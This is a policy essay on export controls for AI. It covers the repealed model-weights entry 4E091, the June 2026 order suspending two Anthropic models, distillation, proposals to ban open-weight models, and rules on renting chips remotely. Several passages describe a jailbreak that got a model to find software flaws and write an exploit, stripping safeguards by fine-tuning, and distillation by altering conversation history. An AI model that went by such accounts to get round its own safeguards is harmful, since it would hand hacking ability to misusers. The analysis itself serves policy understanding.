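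Encryption fits this pattern less well, because it was the easiest of the four to copy, yet Diffie and Landau say the controls worked for decades. When a few suppliers dominate the market, as American software companies did, controls can apparently slow the general use of something easy to copy, though not its use by foreign governments.

Estimates of export controls' total effect are poor. In 1987 a National Academy of Sciences committee put the West five to ten years ahead of the Soviet Union in technology, but much of that lead may have come from weaknesses in the Soviet economy. According to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*, the committee also cited Defense Department studies estimating that acquiring the technology blocked by the controls would save the Soviet military $500 million to $1 billion a year. The studies also estimated that the United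 States would have to spend $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion more on defence in response.

The academy estimated that the controls cost American exporters $9.3 billion a year, according to *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse*. If the defence figures are also annual, that cost is within their range. It is therefore unclear, even from the Pentagon's own numbers, whether the controls saved more than they cost.

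### Political will and allied agreement

A lack of government will or allied agreement does not easily explain why encryption controls failed. The Clinton administration had spent years defending its influence over encryption, and it gave up the general limit on key length just nine months after its allies had agreed to a new limit for mass-market products.

Since 2022 the allies have had the will and broad agreement to keep machine tools from Russia, but Russia has bought them from China. The Office of Technology Assessment's comparison of weapons also suggests that will and agreement are not enough. Governments had agreed to oppose the spread of both nuclear and biological weapons, yet the agency expected export controls to be far more effective against nuclear weapons, though this was an expert judgement rather than a measured result.

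Allied agreement matters most when the allies make the item. The Dutch government could keep EUV machines from China by withholding one company's licence, because nobody else made them. If dozens of companies had made them, many more governments would have had to agree. Having few suppliers therefore makes agreement easier to reach and the item harder to replace.

Political will probably explains how long a control lasts better than it explains how much the control slows the target. This is hard to test, because people tend to judge a government's determination by how long it keeps the control. The life jackets on the American list suggest that a control can also survive because nobody has bothered to remove it.

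### Four famous cases

With eight conditions and only four cases, many weightings would fit the results. Anyone who knows how a case ended can also adjust the scores to match. The gene synthesis case adds little to the test so far, because its main rules have not fully taken effect and nobody can count the attacks that screening has prevented.

Most of these cases became famous because of a scandal or a political fight, such as the Toshiba sale and the Clipper chip. Controls that worked quietly get less attention. The Office of Technology Assessment mentions one that blocked the transfer of solid-fuel missile technology from Argentina's Condor programme to Iraq.

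Four cases are still enough to disprove some general claims. Encryption shows that governments can sometimes slow the spread of something easy to copy, and the rule on five-axis mills shows that they don't always drop a control soon after its administrators find it ineffective.

The computer limit of the early 1990s is a partial check on these conditions, because it was not one of the four cases. It faced foreign competition, its threshold tracked danger badly, it heavily burdened ordinary trade, and it was revised slowly. The conditions would have predicted trouble, and the government did raise the limit to at least 40 times its old level. But researchers wrote about that limit because it was already in difficulty. A fairer test would score a random sample of entries from an old control list before looking up what happened to each one.

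## Can AI model weights be controlled as an item?

AI model weights were on the American export control list from January 2025 to November 2026. The government never enforced the entry, so there are no results to judge it by. But the eight conditions drawn from the older regimes help show how well such a control could have worked.

A model's weights are the numbers set during training. Anyone who has the weights, the architecture (the arrangement of calculations that uses them) and enough chips can run the model. A trillion weights at two bytes each make a two-terabyte file, which fits on a portable drive. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download this file, while developers of closed models keep it private and usually sell access to the model over a network.

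### What entry 4E091 covered

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Most of it concerned AI chips. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) listed cyberattacks and mass surveillance among adversaries' uses of AI, and said the world's AI should run "on American rails".

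The rule's entry for weights, 4E091, used training compute as its threshold. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it covered closed models whose training took 10^26 or more computational operations. A developer can estimate that number before training starts:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, such as a word or part of one. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per weight to predict what comes next, and about four more to work out how to correct the weights. Training a model with a trillion weights would therefore reach 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion tokens. If each chip completed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 20,000 chips would need about five months.

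The entry had two exemptions. It left out open-weight models, and it left out closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one, even if they were above the threshold. Three invented models show the effect:

| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Operations | Open or closed | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Closed | No: it is below the threshold |
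| Birch | 2 trillion | 20 trillion | 2.4 × 10^26 | Closed | Yes, unless an open-weight model is more powerful |
| Cedar | 2 trillion | 20 trillion | 2.4 × 10^26 | Open | No: its weights are public |

The control would not cover Alder even if better training methods made it as capable as Birch. It would stop covering Birch if somebody released a more powerful open-weight model, or if Birch's own developer published the weights. The developer could publish them without the permission it would need to give them to a Brazilian bank.

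*The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises this result because the control reached only a narrow class of models. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* gives a practical reason for the exemption: nobody can contain the worldwide distribution of weights once they are published. This explains why BIS did not try to control weights that were already public, but not why a developer should be free to publish new ones.

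The exemption for weaker closed models was better designed, because the control on a closed model would end as soon as the public could download a better one. This worked like an automatic finding of foreign availability, whereas the rule on five-axis mills stayed unchanged for four years after such a finding.

### Destinations and storage

Under the US AI Diffusion Rule, whether a company could send covered model weights abroad without a licence depended on where they would go and where the recipient had its headquarters (AGORA, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025).

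| Destination | Recipient based in the US or one of 18 allied countries | Recipient based elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The 18 allied countries | No licence needed | Licence needed |
| Most other countries | No licence needed if the storage site met security conditions | Licence needed |
| Arms-embargoed countries, such as China and Russia, and Macau | No exception available | No exception available |

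Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes the security conditions as strict standards for cybersecurity, physical security, staff and supply-chain independence. They mattered because a licence requirement does not prevent model weights from being stolen. Controls on machine tools have less need of such conditions because a milling machine is much harder to steal than a file.

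BIS also claimed authority over weights that foreign companies produced in foreign data centres, if the data centre used advanced chips under American jurisdiction. The control also covered later versions of the weights, such as those made by fine-tuning a model (training it a little further for a particular task) or quantising it (storing each weight less precisely to save space).

If a customer from outside the allied group wanted to rent computers to train a model above the threshold, the cloud company was supposed to treat the request as a warning sign, like a bakery's order for a high-performance computer, and ask whether the customer intended to export the model.

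### From non-enforcement to repeal

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, and until January 2026 to meet the storage conditions. The Commerce Department announced on 13 May that it would not enforce any of it. BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". Seven Republican senators had written in April that it would lead other countries to buy cheap Chinese substitutes. These objections mostly concerned the rule as a whole and its limits on chips, so the decision is only weak evidence that a control on weights was unworkable.

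A press release could not repeal the regulation. Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) whether the announcement counted as a rule that Congress had a right to review. Commerce replied that it had only begun a longer process. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision dated 12 May, accepted this argument about the planned repeal but not about the order to stop enforcement, which already applied to everyone. Commerce should therefore have sent the order to Congress before it took effect.

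The rule was still law, but officials had promised not to enforce it. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking transactions against it, because the government has five years to bring a case and could reverse that decision.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026, ending the uncertainty. The rescission also removed entry 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

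In the same document, BIS created an end-use control on chips. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. The limit is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 design. At the speed assumed above, those chips would take about ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so the new control applies to much smaller amounts of computing than the old one did. But it covers the chips used to train and run models, and the finished weights are no longer a listed item. The government can still single out a model, as it did in June 2026 with a directive to the AI company Anthropic.

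### Unreleased weights and published weights

Unreleased and published weights are the same kind of file, but they score very differently on the eight conditions. These ratings are judgements about late 2026.

| Condition | Unreleased weights of a leading model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Few suppliers | Good: a few companies hold them | Poor: anyone who has downloaded them can pass them on |
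| No outside supply | Mixed: open models are some months behind | Poor: the best ones come from China |
| Hard to copy | Mixed: copying is easy, but only for someone who gets in | Poor: one download is enough |
| Threshold tracks danger | Mixed: training compute is a rough guide to ability | Mixed: the same, but users can also remove safeguards |
| Little interference with legitimate use | Good: most customers need only access over a network | Poor: researchers and small companies need the file |
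| Observable use | Good: the developer runs the model | Poor: the developer sees nothing after the download |
| Suppliers cooperate | Good: developers guard the file for commercial reasons | Poor: the industry campaigns against restrictions |
| Regular revision | Mixed: one exemption in 4E091 moved with the market, but nobody tested the process | Poor: 4E091 never covered them |

Unreleased model weights are somewhat like ASML's EUV machines, because only a few companies have them and those companies are careful about who gets them. Once the developer publishes the weights, they are much more like a 1990s encryption program, and the developer can't undo this.

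The good scores in the first column also mean that an export control would add less than it seems to. A closed developer already refuses to hand its weights to strangers, because it would lose its business of selling access. But without a legal requirement, it may not spend enough on security to keep out a foreign intelligence agency. The storage conditions were therefore probably the most useful part of 4E091.

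### Does training compute show what a model can do?

Training compute has practical advantages as a threshold. The developer knows the figure in advance, and an inspector could compare it with the number of chips and the length of the training run. The Biden administration had already used a compute threshold in its October 2023 executive order on AI.

However, compute measures what went into a model rather than its capabilities. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that progress depends less and less on computing power, because developers keep finding more efficient ways to design and run models. Its example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released highly competitive open-weight models even though export controls limited its supply of chips.

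Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves every eight months. A model that took 10^26 operations to train in January 2025 would take only 1.25 × 10^25 in January 2027, so a developer could match a controlled model while staying far below the threshold. Over the same period, leading companies would build larger training clusters, and more of their ordinary products would exceed the threshold. A fixed compute threshold can therefore miss capable models while also catching ordinary products, whereas the old limit on computer exports mainly had the second problem.

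Models can also become more capable after the main training run. A developer can let a model work longer on each question, or give it tools such as a web browser, without increasing the number of operations used in training.

The alternative is to test what each model can do, but testers can do this only once the model exists, and they may miss abilities that a more persistent user would find. Compute may be more useful for deciding which models to test than for deciding which to refuse a license. Officials already use the number of axes on a machine tool in much this way.

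### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student's developer sends the teacher many questions, records the answers and trains the student to produce similar ones. If the teacher's outputs also include its reasoning steps, the developer can train the student on those too.

The student can be much smaller than the teacher. Suppose somebody trains a student with 100 billion weights on 5 trillion tokens, only some of which come from the teacher. By the formula above, that takes 3 × 10^24 operations, about a thirtieth of the 4E091 threshold and an eightieth of what Birch needed. The teacher's weights never leave the developer's computers. The student's weights are new rather than a modified copy of the teacher's, so the rule on fine-tuned and quantised versions probably would not have covered them.

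In October 2026 Anthropic reported industrial-scale attempts to distil its Claude models (CTB with Zhou Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026). Altering the history of a conversation can expose a model's reasoning, so Anthropic responded by preventing users from doing this. It also separated its older models more strictly from newer ones. Anthropic has a commercial interest in blaming rivals' progress on copying. Outsiders cannot easily determine how much the Chinese models owe to distillation, because their developers were also making their own progress.

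By mid-October the US government had not put any Chinese developer of open-weight models on the Entity List over these allegations. A listing would not remove the copies of a model that people had already downloaded.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

*Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, an undated article by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, puts the performance of the best open-weight models about 15 per cent below that of closed ones. This percentage is hard to convert into a delay, because a 15 per cent lower score could mean a lag of weeks on one test and a year on another. By late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and some months behind the leading closed models, and further behind what the American companies had built but not released.

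The Chinese models are also good enough to take customers. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) describes DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot as competing with OpenAI and Anthropic by offering cheaper models that customers can adapt and run themselves. The release of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026 set off what *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) calls a year's worth of policy debate in one news cycle.

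If open-weight models are eight months behind closed ones, keeping a closed model's weights from an adversary delays the adversary by at most about eight months, because it can then download a comparable model. The delay would be longer only if the control also slowed the developers who are catching up. Even a delay of eight months may be useful if companies can use the time to repair the software flaws that the model can find.

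Foreign supply could also shrink without any American action. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for openness in AI but also for security and controllability. Webster concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance the two. A Lawfare column that month predicted that frequent releases of powerful open-weight models would soon end, because the Chinese government would not stay comfortable for long with models that anyone could use to cause chaos.

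### Are weights speech?

If weights are speech under the First Amendment, American courts would review a law requiring permission to publish them much more strictly. The judges in the Bernstein and Junger encryption cases protected source code partly because programmers use it to express ideas to one another. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights are different because they work mainly as instructions for a machine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

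Another article in Lawfare takes the opposite view of language models, arguing that they have a strong claim to count as "pure speech" because developers make them from human expression and they model expression. Courts would then apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a restriction is narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* replies that a chatbot's answers are not really messages from one person to another, because neither the developer nor the user needs to agree with them. But it accepts that some laws on weights could be unconstitutional.

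Rozenshtein's distinction seems right for the file itself, since people learn little from reading a trillion numbers. It is less convincing when a researcher publishes the weights of a small model so that others can check an experiment. His title rejects only a "general" right, so such cases could be exceptions.

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the question unsettled but still wants any licensing system to include First Amendment protections. The Supreme Court set out such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, where it required a quick decision, a prompt hearing before a judge, and a censor who bears the burden of proof. Export licensing falls far short of that standard because it involves long waits and offers few chances to challenge a refusal in court.

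### What could a ban still stop?

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints". Before publication, a government can restrict the chips, require the developer to guard the weights, or review the decision to publish. After publication, the best remaining candidates for a chokepoint are the companies that host the weights or rent out the computers needed to run them. A very large model needs many expensive chips, so an ordinary user is likely to rent them.

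*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether a government could implement it. A full American ban would need at least three parts. Officials would have to define which models it covered, with all the difficulties of a compute threshold. They would have to stop American developers from publishing those models, which raises the free-speech question. And they would have to forbid American websites from hosting foreign models and American companies from running them.

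The third part would work best against law-abiding companies. A criminal could still get the file from a foreign website or a friend and run it on rented computers abroad. Like the old encryption limits, the ban would affect ordinary customers more than capable adversaries.

A narrower rule would bar developers from sharing weights with unapproved foreigners. According to an article in Just Security, developers would then have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which would end open access, and the rule would do little about misuse at home.

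Another objection concerns the effects abroad. Another Just Security article argues that most governments, universities and start-ups can't afford to build leading models or to depend entirely on closed ones, so they will build on open models, and would use Chinese ones if American developers stopped publishing theirs. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes China's releases as a commercial strategy of giving the weights away and selling the products and services around them. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, discusses the consequences for "AI sovereignty", meaning a country's control over the AI it relies on.

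### Blocking a release

One argument for controlling weights before release is that nobody can undo a release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2025) notes that users can modify open-weight models as they like and run them without oversight. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that users can also remove the safeguards, often by fine-tuning. It proposes that developers open a model in stages as they show that each stage is safe. A provider that finds a dangerous flaw in a hosted model can switch the model off the same day. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but people who want to misuse the model will keep the old one.

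The decision to publish a model's weights is also unusually easy to regulate, because a known company makes it once, before any copies exist outside the company. Officials don't have to work out what thousands of buyers intend.

Opponents of restrictions reply that most of the benefits of open weights are just as irreversible, and that a regulator will see the dangers of a release more clearly than the research and security work it would have made possible. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that defensive AI tools should spread widely and that the companies that provide access to models are often better placed to prevent misuse. *Responsibility follows control* calls irreversibility the strongest argument for restricting a release, but supports blocking one only if product safeguards and rules on use could not prevent a serious danger in time. Tech Policy Press'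 *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* also rejects a ban, but argues that developers of open models, like everyone else, should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level.

Much of this disagreement depends on what people can already download. Suppose an American company wants to publish a model that can find serious software flaws. If a Chinese open-weight model can do the same, blocking the American release protects nobody and deprives the company of its users. If the American model is ten months ahead of anything public, blocking it could give software makers up to ten months to repair the flaws. The case for blocking a release is therefore strongest when the model is well ahead of every open rival and defenders can use the delay to counter the danger it poses.

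Entry 4E091 applied almost this test to closed models by exempting those less powerful than the best open model, but it did not apply the test to the decision to publish weights. Few American releases would have met the test in late 2026. The companies with the most capable models were already keeping their weights private, so a control on publication would mainly have guarded against one of them changing its business strategy.

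## Can access to a hosted model be controlled as an export?

A company that keeps its weights private can still have hundreds of millions of users, who send prompts over the internet and receive replies. In June 2026 the US government treated this service as an export. It ordered Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person used its two newest models, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone.

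### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, including classifiers (smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work.

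On 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), he required an "individually-validated license" for any export of the two models, including deemed exports to foreign people inside the United States. He threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

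The order applied to foreign nationals anywhere, including those employed by Anthropic. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers within hours.

The government was worried about a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described the government's case, saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

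Anthropic replied the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said the vulnerabilities it had seen were minor and already known. It later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could also produce the one exploit.

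Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in this conclusion, and Lutnick's letter contained no evidence to compare it with. If Anthropic was right about Kimi K2.7, the order could not have kept this particular ability from Chinese intelligence. But Anthropic had tested only what the reported jailbreak exposed. Officials could reasonably have worried that a better jailbreak would release much more of the model's hacking ability, and Anthropic itself thought somebody would probably find one eventually.

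On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, citing "significant progress" (Fortune, 2026). He exempted Anthropic's own foreign staff, "certain trusted partners" and those partners' foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Mythos 5 therefore came back before Fable 5, although it had fewer safeguards. This was probably because the government could approve a short list of Mythos 5 users, whereas nobody could draw up such a list for Fable 5.

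The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extremely strong. The new classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

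Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, warn it quickly about serious jailbreaks, and provide computing power for joint research. It began drafting a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. One criterion is how much a jailbreak lets a user do that existing tools can't. By Anthropic's account, the technique that led to the order would score low on this criterion.

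The dispute ended with changes to the product and new commitments from its maker. Encryption licensing had often worked similarly in the 1990s, with companies changing their products to satisfy officials before they applied.

Meanwhile, the controls had burdened everyone who used the models. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss of access had weakened allies' cyber capabilities. Rozenshtein pointed out that barring Anthropic's foreign employees might also exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

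### An end-use rule that covered every use

Lutnick's letter was much broader than is-informed letters normally are, because it required a licence for every foreign customer. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the Commerce Department regularly sends these letters to American sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment to require licences for sales to particular customers in China.

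He relied on two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries, such as China, Russia and Venezuela.

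Section 744.22 controls exports based on who will use them and for what, but the order also covered a Canadian lawyer using the models to draft a contract. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But it calls a worldwide requirement on those grounds, regardless of country or use, "without precedent".

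In practice the order was a component control on two named products, with no technical threshold. A competitor could have offered a model with the same abilities without a licence, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models. Some commentators suspected the government was singling out Anthropic, which the Defense Department had labelled a supply-chain risk earlier in the year. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. A published threshold would have made it easier to tell whether that suspicion was fair.

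IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* offers a less political explanation. Export control was probably the only legal tool immediately available, so the focus on foreigners came from the tool rather than from a wish to cut off allies. This is plausible, since a jailbreak is as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one. The speed of the decision also fits this explanation. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

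### Does a reply release the model?

Even if the government may control a model, it still has to show that using the model counts as an export. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a prompt and a reply are not a release. The user sends text, the provider's computers run the model, and the user gets text back without seeing the weights, the architecture or the source code.

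BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access does not count as one because it does not reveal the underlying technology. An engineer at Anthropic who works directly with the weights has more than potential access, so the order may have had a firmer basis for the company's foreign employees than for its customers.

The closest precedents come from cloud computing, where customers use software or processing power on somebody else's computers. BIS advised in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, from the law firm Wiley. BIS similarly took the position that a company could let foreigners use a program on an American server without exporting it,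 as long as they could not download it and received no code, software licence key or controlled technology.

Mayer Brown counts three such opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. Companies had relied on them widely, and all three were still on the BIS website at the end of June 2026. An agency can change its advice, but BIS had not withdrawn the opinions, so other cloud companies could not tell whether they still applied to them.

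Rozenshtein sets out what is probably the government's best argument, which treats the model's reply, rather than the model itself, as the export. The EAR define "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and controlled items include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. If Fable 5 gave a foreign user the information needed to build such a tool, the reply could be an export of technology, and the user would clearly have received it. The Commerce Department cannot review each reply in advance, so it could defend a ban on all foreign access as a precaution if it could show that the safeguards were inadequate.

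Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick's order named the models, not their replies, and did not identify any controlled item that the replies would help someone build. BIS had also said that potential access was not a release, and replies that a model has not yet written are only potential access. In practice, almost all replies, such as a summary of a contract, contain nothing that export law controls. The argument therefore justifies a complete ban only if the safeguards fail often enough on dangerous requests, and the two sides disagreed about whether they do.

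The government could also point to distillation, in which a rival uses a model's replies to reproduce much of the model. If enough replies make this possible, access might amount to a slow release of the technology. The Harvard Law Review compares distillation to recovering source code from object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes do this, but the deemed-export rule still excludes object code.

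The comparison works well for someone who asks a few dozen questions a day. It is less convincing for a customer who sends millions of questions to train a competing model, although a limit on volume would deal with that customer without cutting off the others.

Other legal powers also have gaps. Treasury sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, so American law can restrict a service without calling it an export of goods. But the statute behind those sanctions protects "informational materials", which may include a model's replies, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter. Mayer Brown suggests BIS could publish technical limits for such models under 0Y521, a holding category on the control list. Developers would then know which models were covered, but not whether using one was an export.

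Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes litigation software and has employees in Canada, used Fable 5 in its work. On 23 June it sued in federal court in Washington to cancel the order, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its legal authority and that the models were informational materials. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. No judge ruled on the claim, so the case did not settle the question, and the government could try the same theory again.

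### The Remote Access Security Act

In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend the 2018 act to give BIS explicit power to regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. The bill was still pending at the end of June.

Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both treat the bill as a sign that existing law does not cover remote access, since the House would otherwise have had little reason to pass it. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes write a law to confirm a power that an agency may already have.

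The bill would not resolve every difficulty with the June order, because the government would still have to show that the model itself, and not only its weights, was an item subject to the EAR.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

BIS took a different approach in November. Its earlier advice on cloud computing had left a gap in the controls on advanced AI chips. A Chinese company that could not buy the chips could rent time on the same chips in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives closing this gap as the purpose of the new rule, and says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.)

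BIS had already tried to limit remote access through licence conditions. Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, a buyer of certain chips in China had to screen its customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the November rule in the document that repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule created section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations, which requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips to customers in Macau or arms-embargoed countries. A company counts as a customer from one of these places if its ultimate parent has its headquarters there. BIS reviews licence applications case by case.

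"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 has about 15,800 units. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds up the processing performance of data centres that are networked to work as one.

Suppose a Chinese company rents 500 H100s at one site in Norway (7.9 million units) and 400 at another (6.3 million). Neither site exceeds the limit alone, but if the two are linked, the total is 14.2 million and the rule applies.

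The rule can also apply long after the chips arrive. Suppose the Norwegian operator bought them to serve local banks and starts renting them to the Chinese company two years later. No chip moves, but BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country, so the operator needs an American licence. The rule therefore covers remote use without calling that use an export, because the controlled item is still the chip.

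Data centres that were already supplying this much computing power have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat probably matters more to data centres than to most buyers of machine tools, because data centres need new chips to stay competitive.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people in online shops and on social media. To use the exemption, an operator has to know what the chips are doing as well as who is renting them. A customer could rent the chips for recommendations and then train a language model on them, so the exemption brings back the problem of checking whether customers use the chips as they promised.

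Sellers and data centres must also investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. A Chinese company could still try to hide behind an intermediary. BIS seems to have expected some evasion, because it supplemented the end-use rule with a separate licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it considers the risk of diversion higher. This requirement is largely countrywide, but American-owned companies are exempt if they meet reporting conditions.

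Wiley's lawyers conclude that BIS has narrowed its old position on cloud computing but not entirely overturned it. BIS says the new restrictions apply to supplies for overseas data centres, so they apparently would not cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States. The Remote Access Security Act could cover that case, because chips in the United States are subject to the EAR even if nobody exports them.

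| | June 2026 letter | November 2026 rule | Remote Access Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What customers use remotely | Two named AI models | Advanced AI chips | Any item subject to the EAR |
| Who needs a licence | Anthropic | The chip supplier or, after a change of use, the data centre | Left to BIS |
| Which customers count | Every foreign person | Companies based in, or with a parent based in, arms-embargoed countries or Macau | Left to BIS |
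| Status | Lifted on 30 June | In force since 19 November | Passed the House in January; pending at the end of June |

### Knowing who is using the model

Anthropic could withdraw two models worldwide within hours and bring them back in stages only because it had kept the weights. It restored access to one model for a list of approved organisations, and changed the other to refuse a particular kind of request. Entry 4E091 covered only weights, so it would not have affected ordinary users of a hosted model.

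A provider can also record what its customers do. Anthropic had required customer data for Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days, partly to investigate jailbreaks.

But Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign. An internet address, which users can disguise, suggests their location but not their nationality. A Canadian working in Ohio looks the same to the provider as an American colleague. When a business buys access for its staff, the provider may know only the business. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* therefore advises both developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls based on users' nationality.

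The November rule requires information that is easier to obtain. A data centre operator has relatively few customers who rent hundreds of expensive chips, and it signs contracts with them and can investigate their owners. To enforce a rule on nationality, the operator of a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users would have to collect identity documents from all of them, and even then it could not be sure who was typing.

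## What can rules on the uses of AI reach?

Rules on uses can reach a bank that uses an AI model to decide who gets a loan, because the bank has an address, a licence and a regulator. They are harder to apply to people using a chatbot, because its provider may not know who they are. The European Union first drafted its main AI law, the AI Act, for organisations like the bank, and later added rules for the companies that develop the models.

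### The two layers of the EU AI Act

The rules in the older layer depend on what an organisation does with AI. They ban a few uses, such as inferring employees' emotions at work (except for medical or safety reasons) and building facial-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting photographs from the internet. A longer list of "high-risk" uses is legal under conditions, including choosing job applicants, marking exams, assessing credit and running critical infrastructure. A separate part covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

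The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its training data, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. The organisation that uses the system must put a competent person in charge of it, watch for problems and keep its logs for at least six months. These are end-use controls applied domestically rather than at the border.

The newer layer covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, regardless of how customers use them. Developers must document the model, give information to companies that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 operations. Developers of systemic-risk models must also test them for dangerous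 behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

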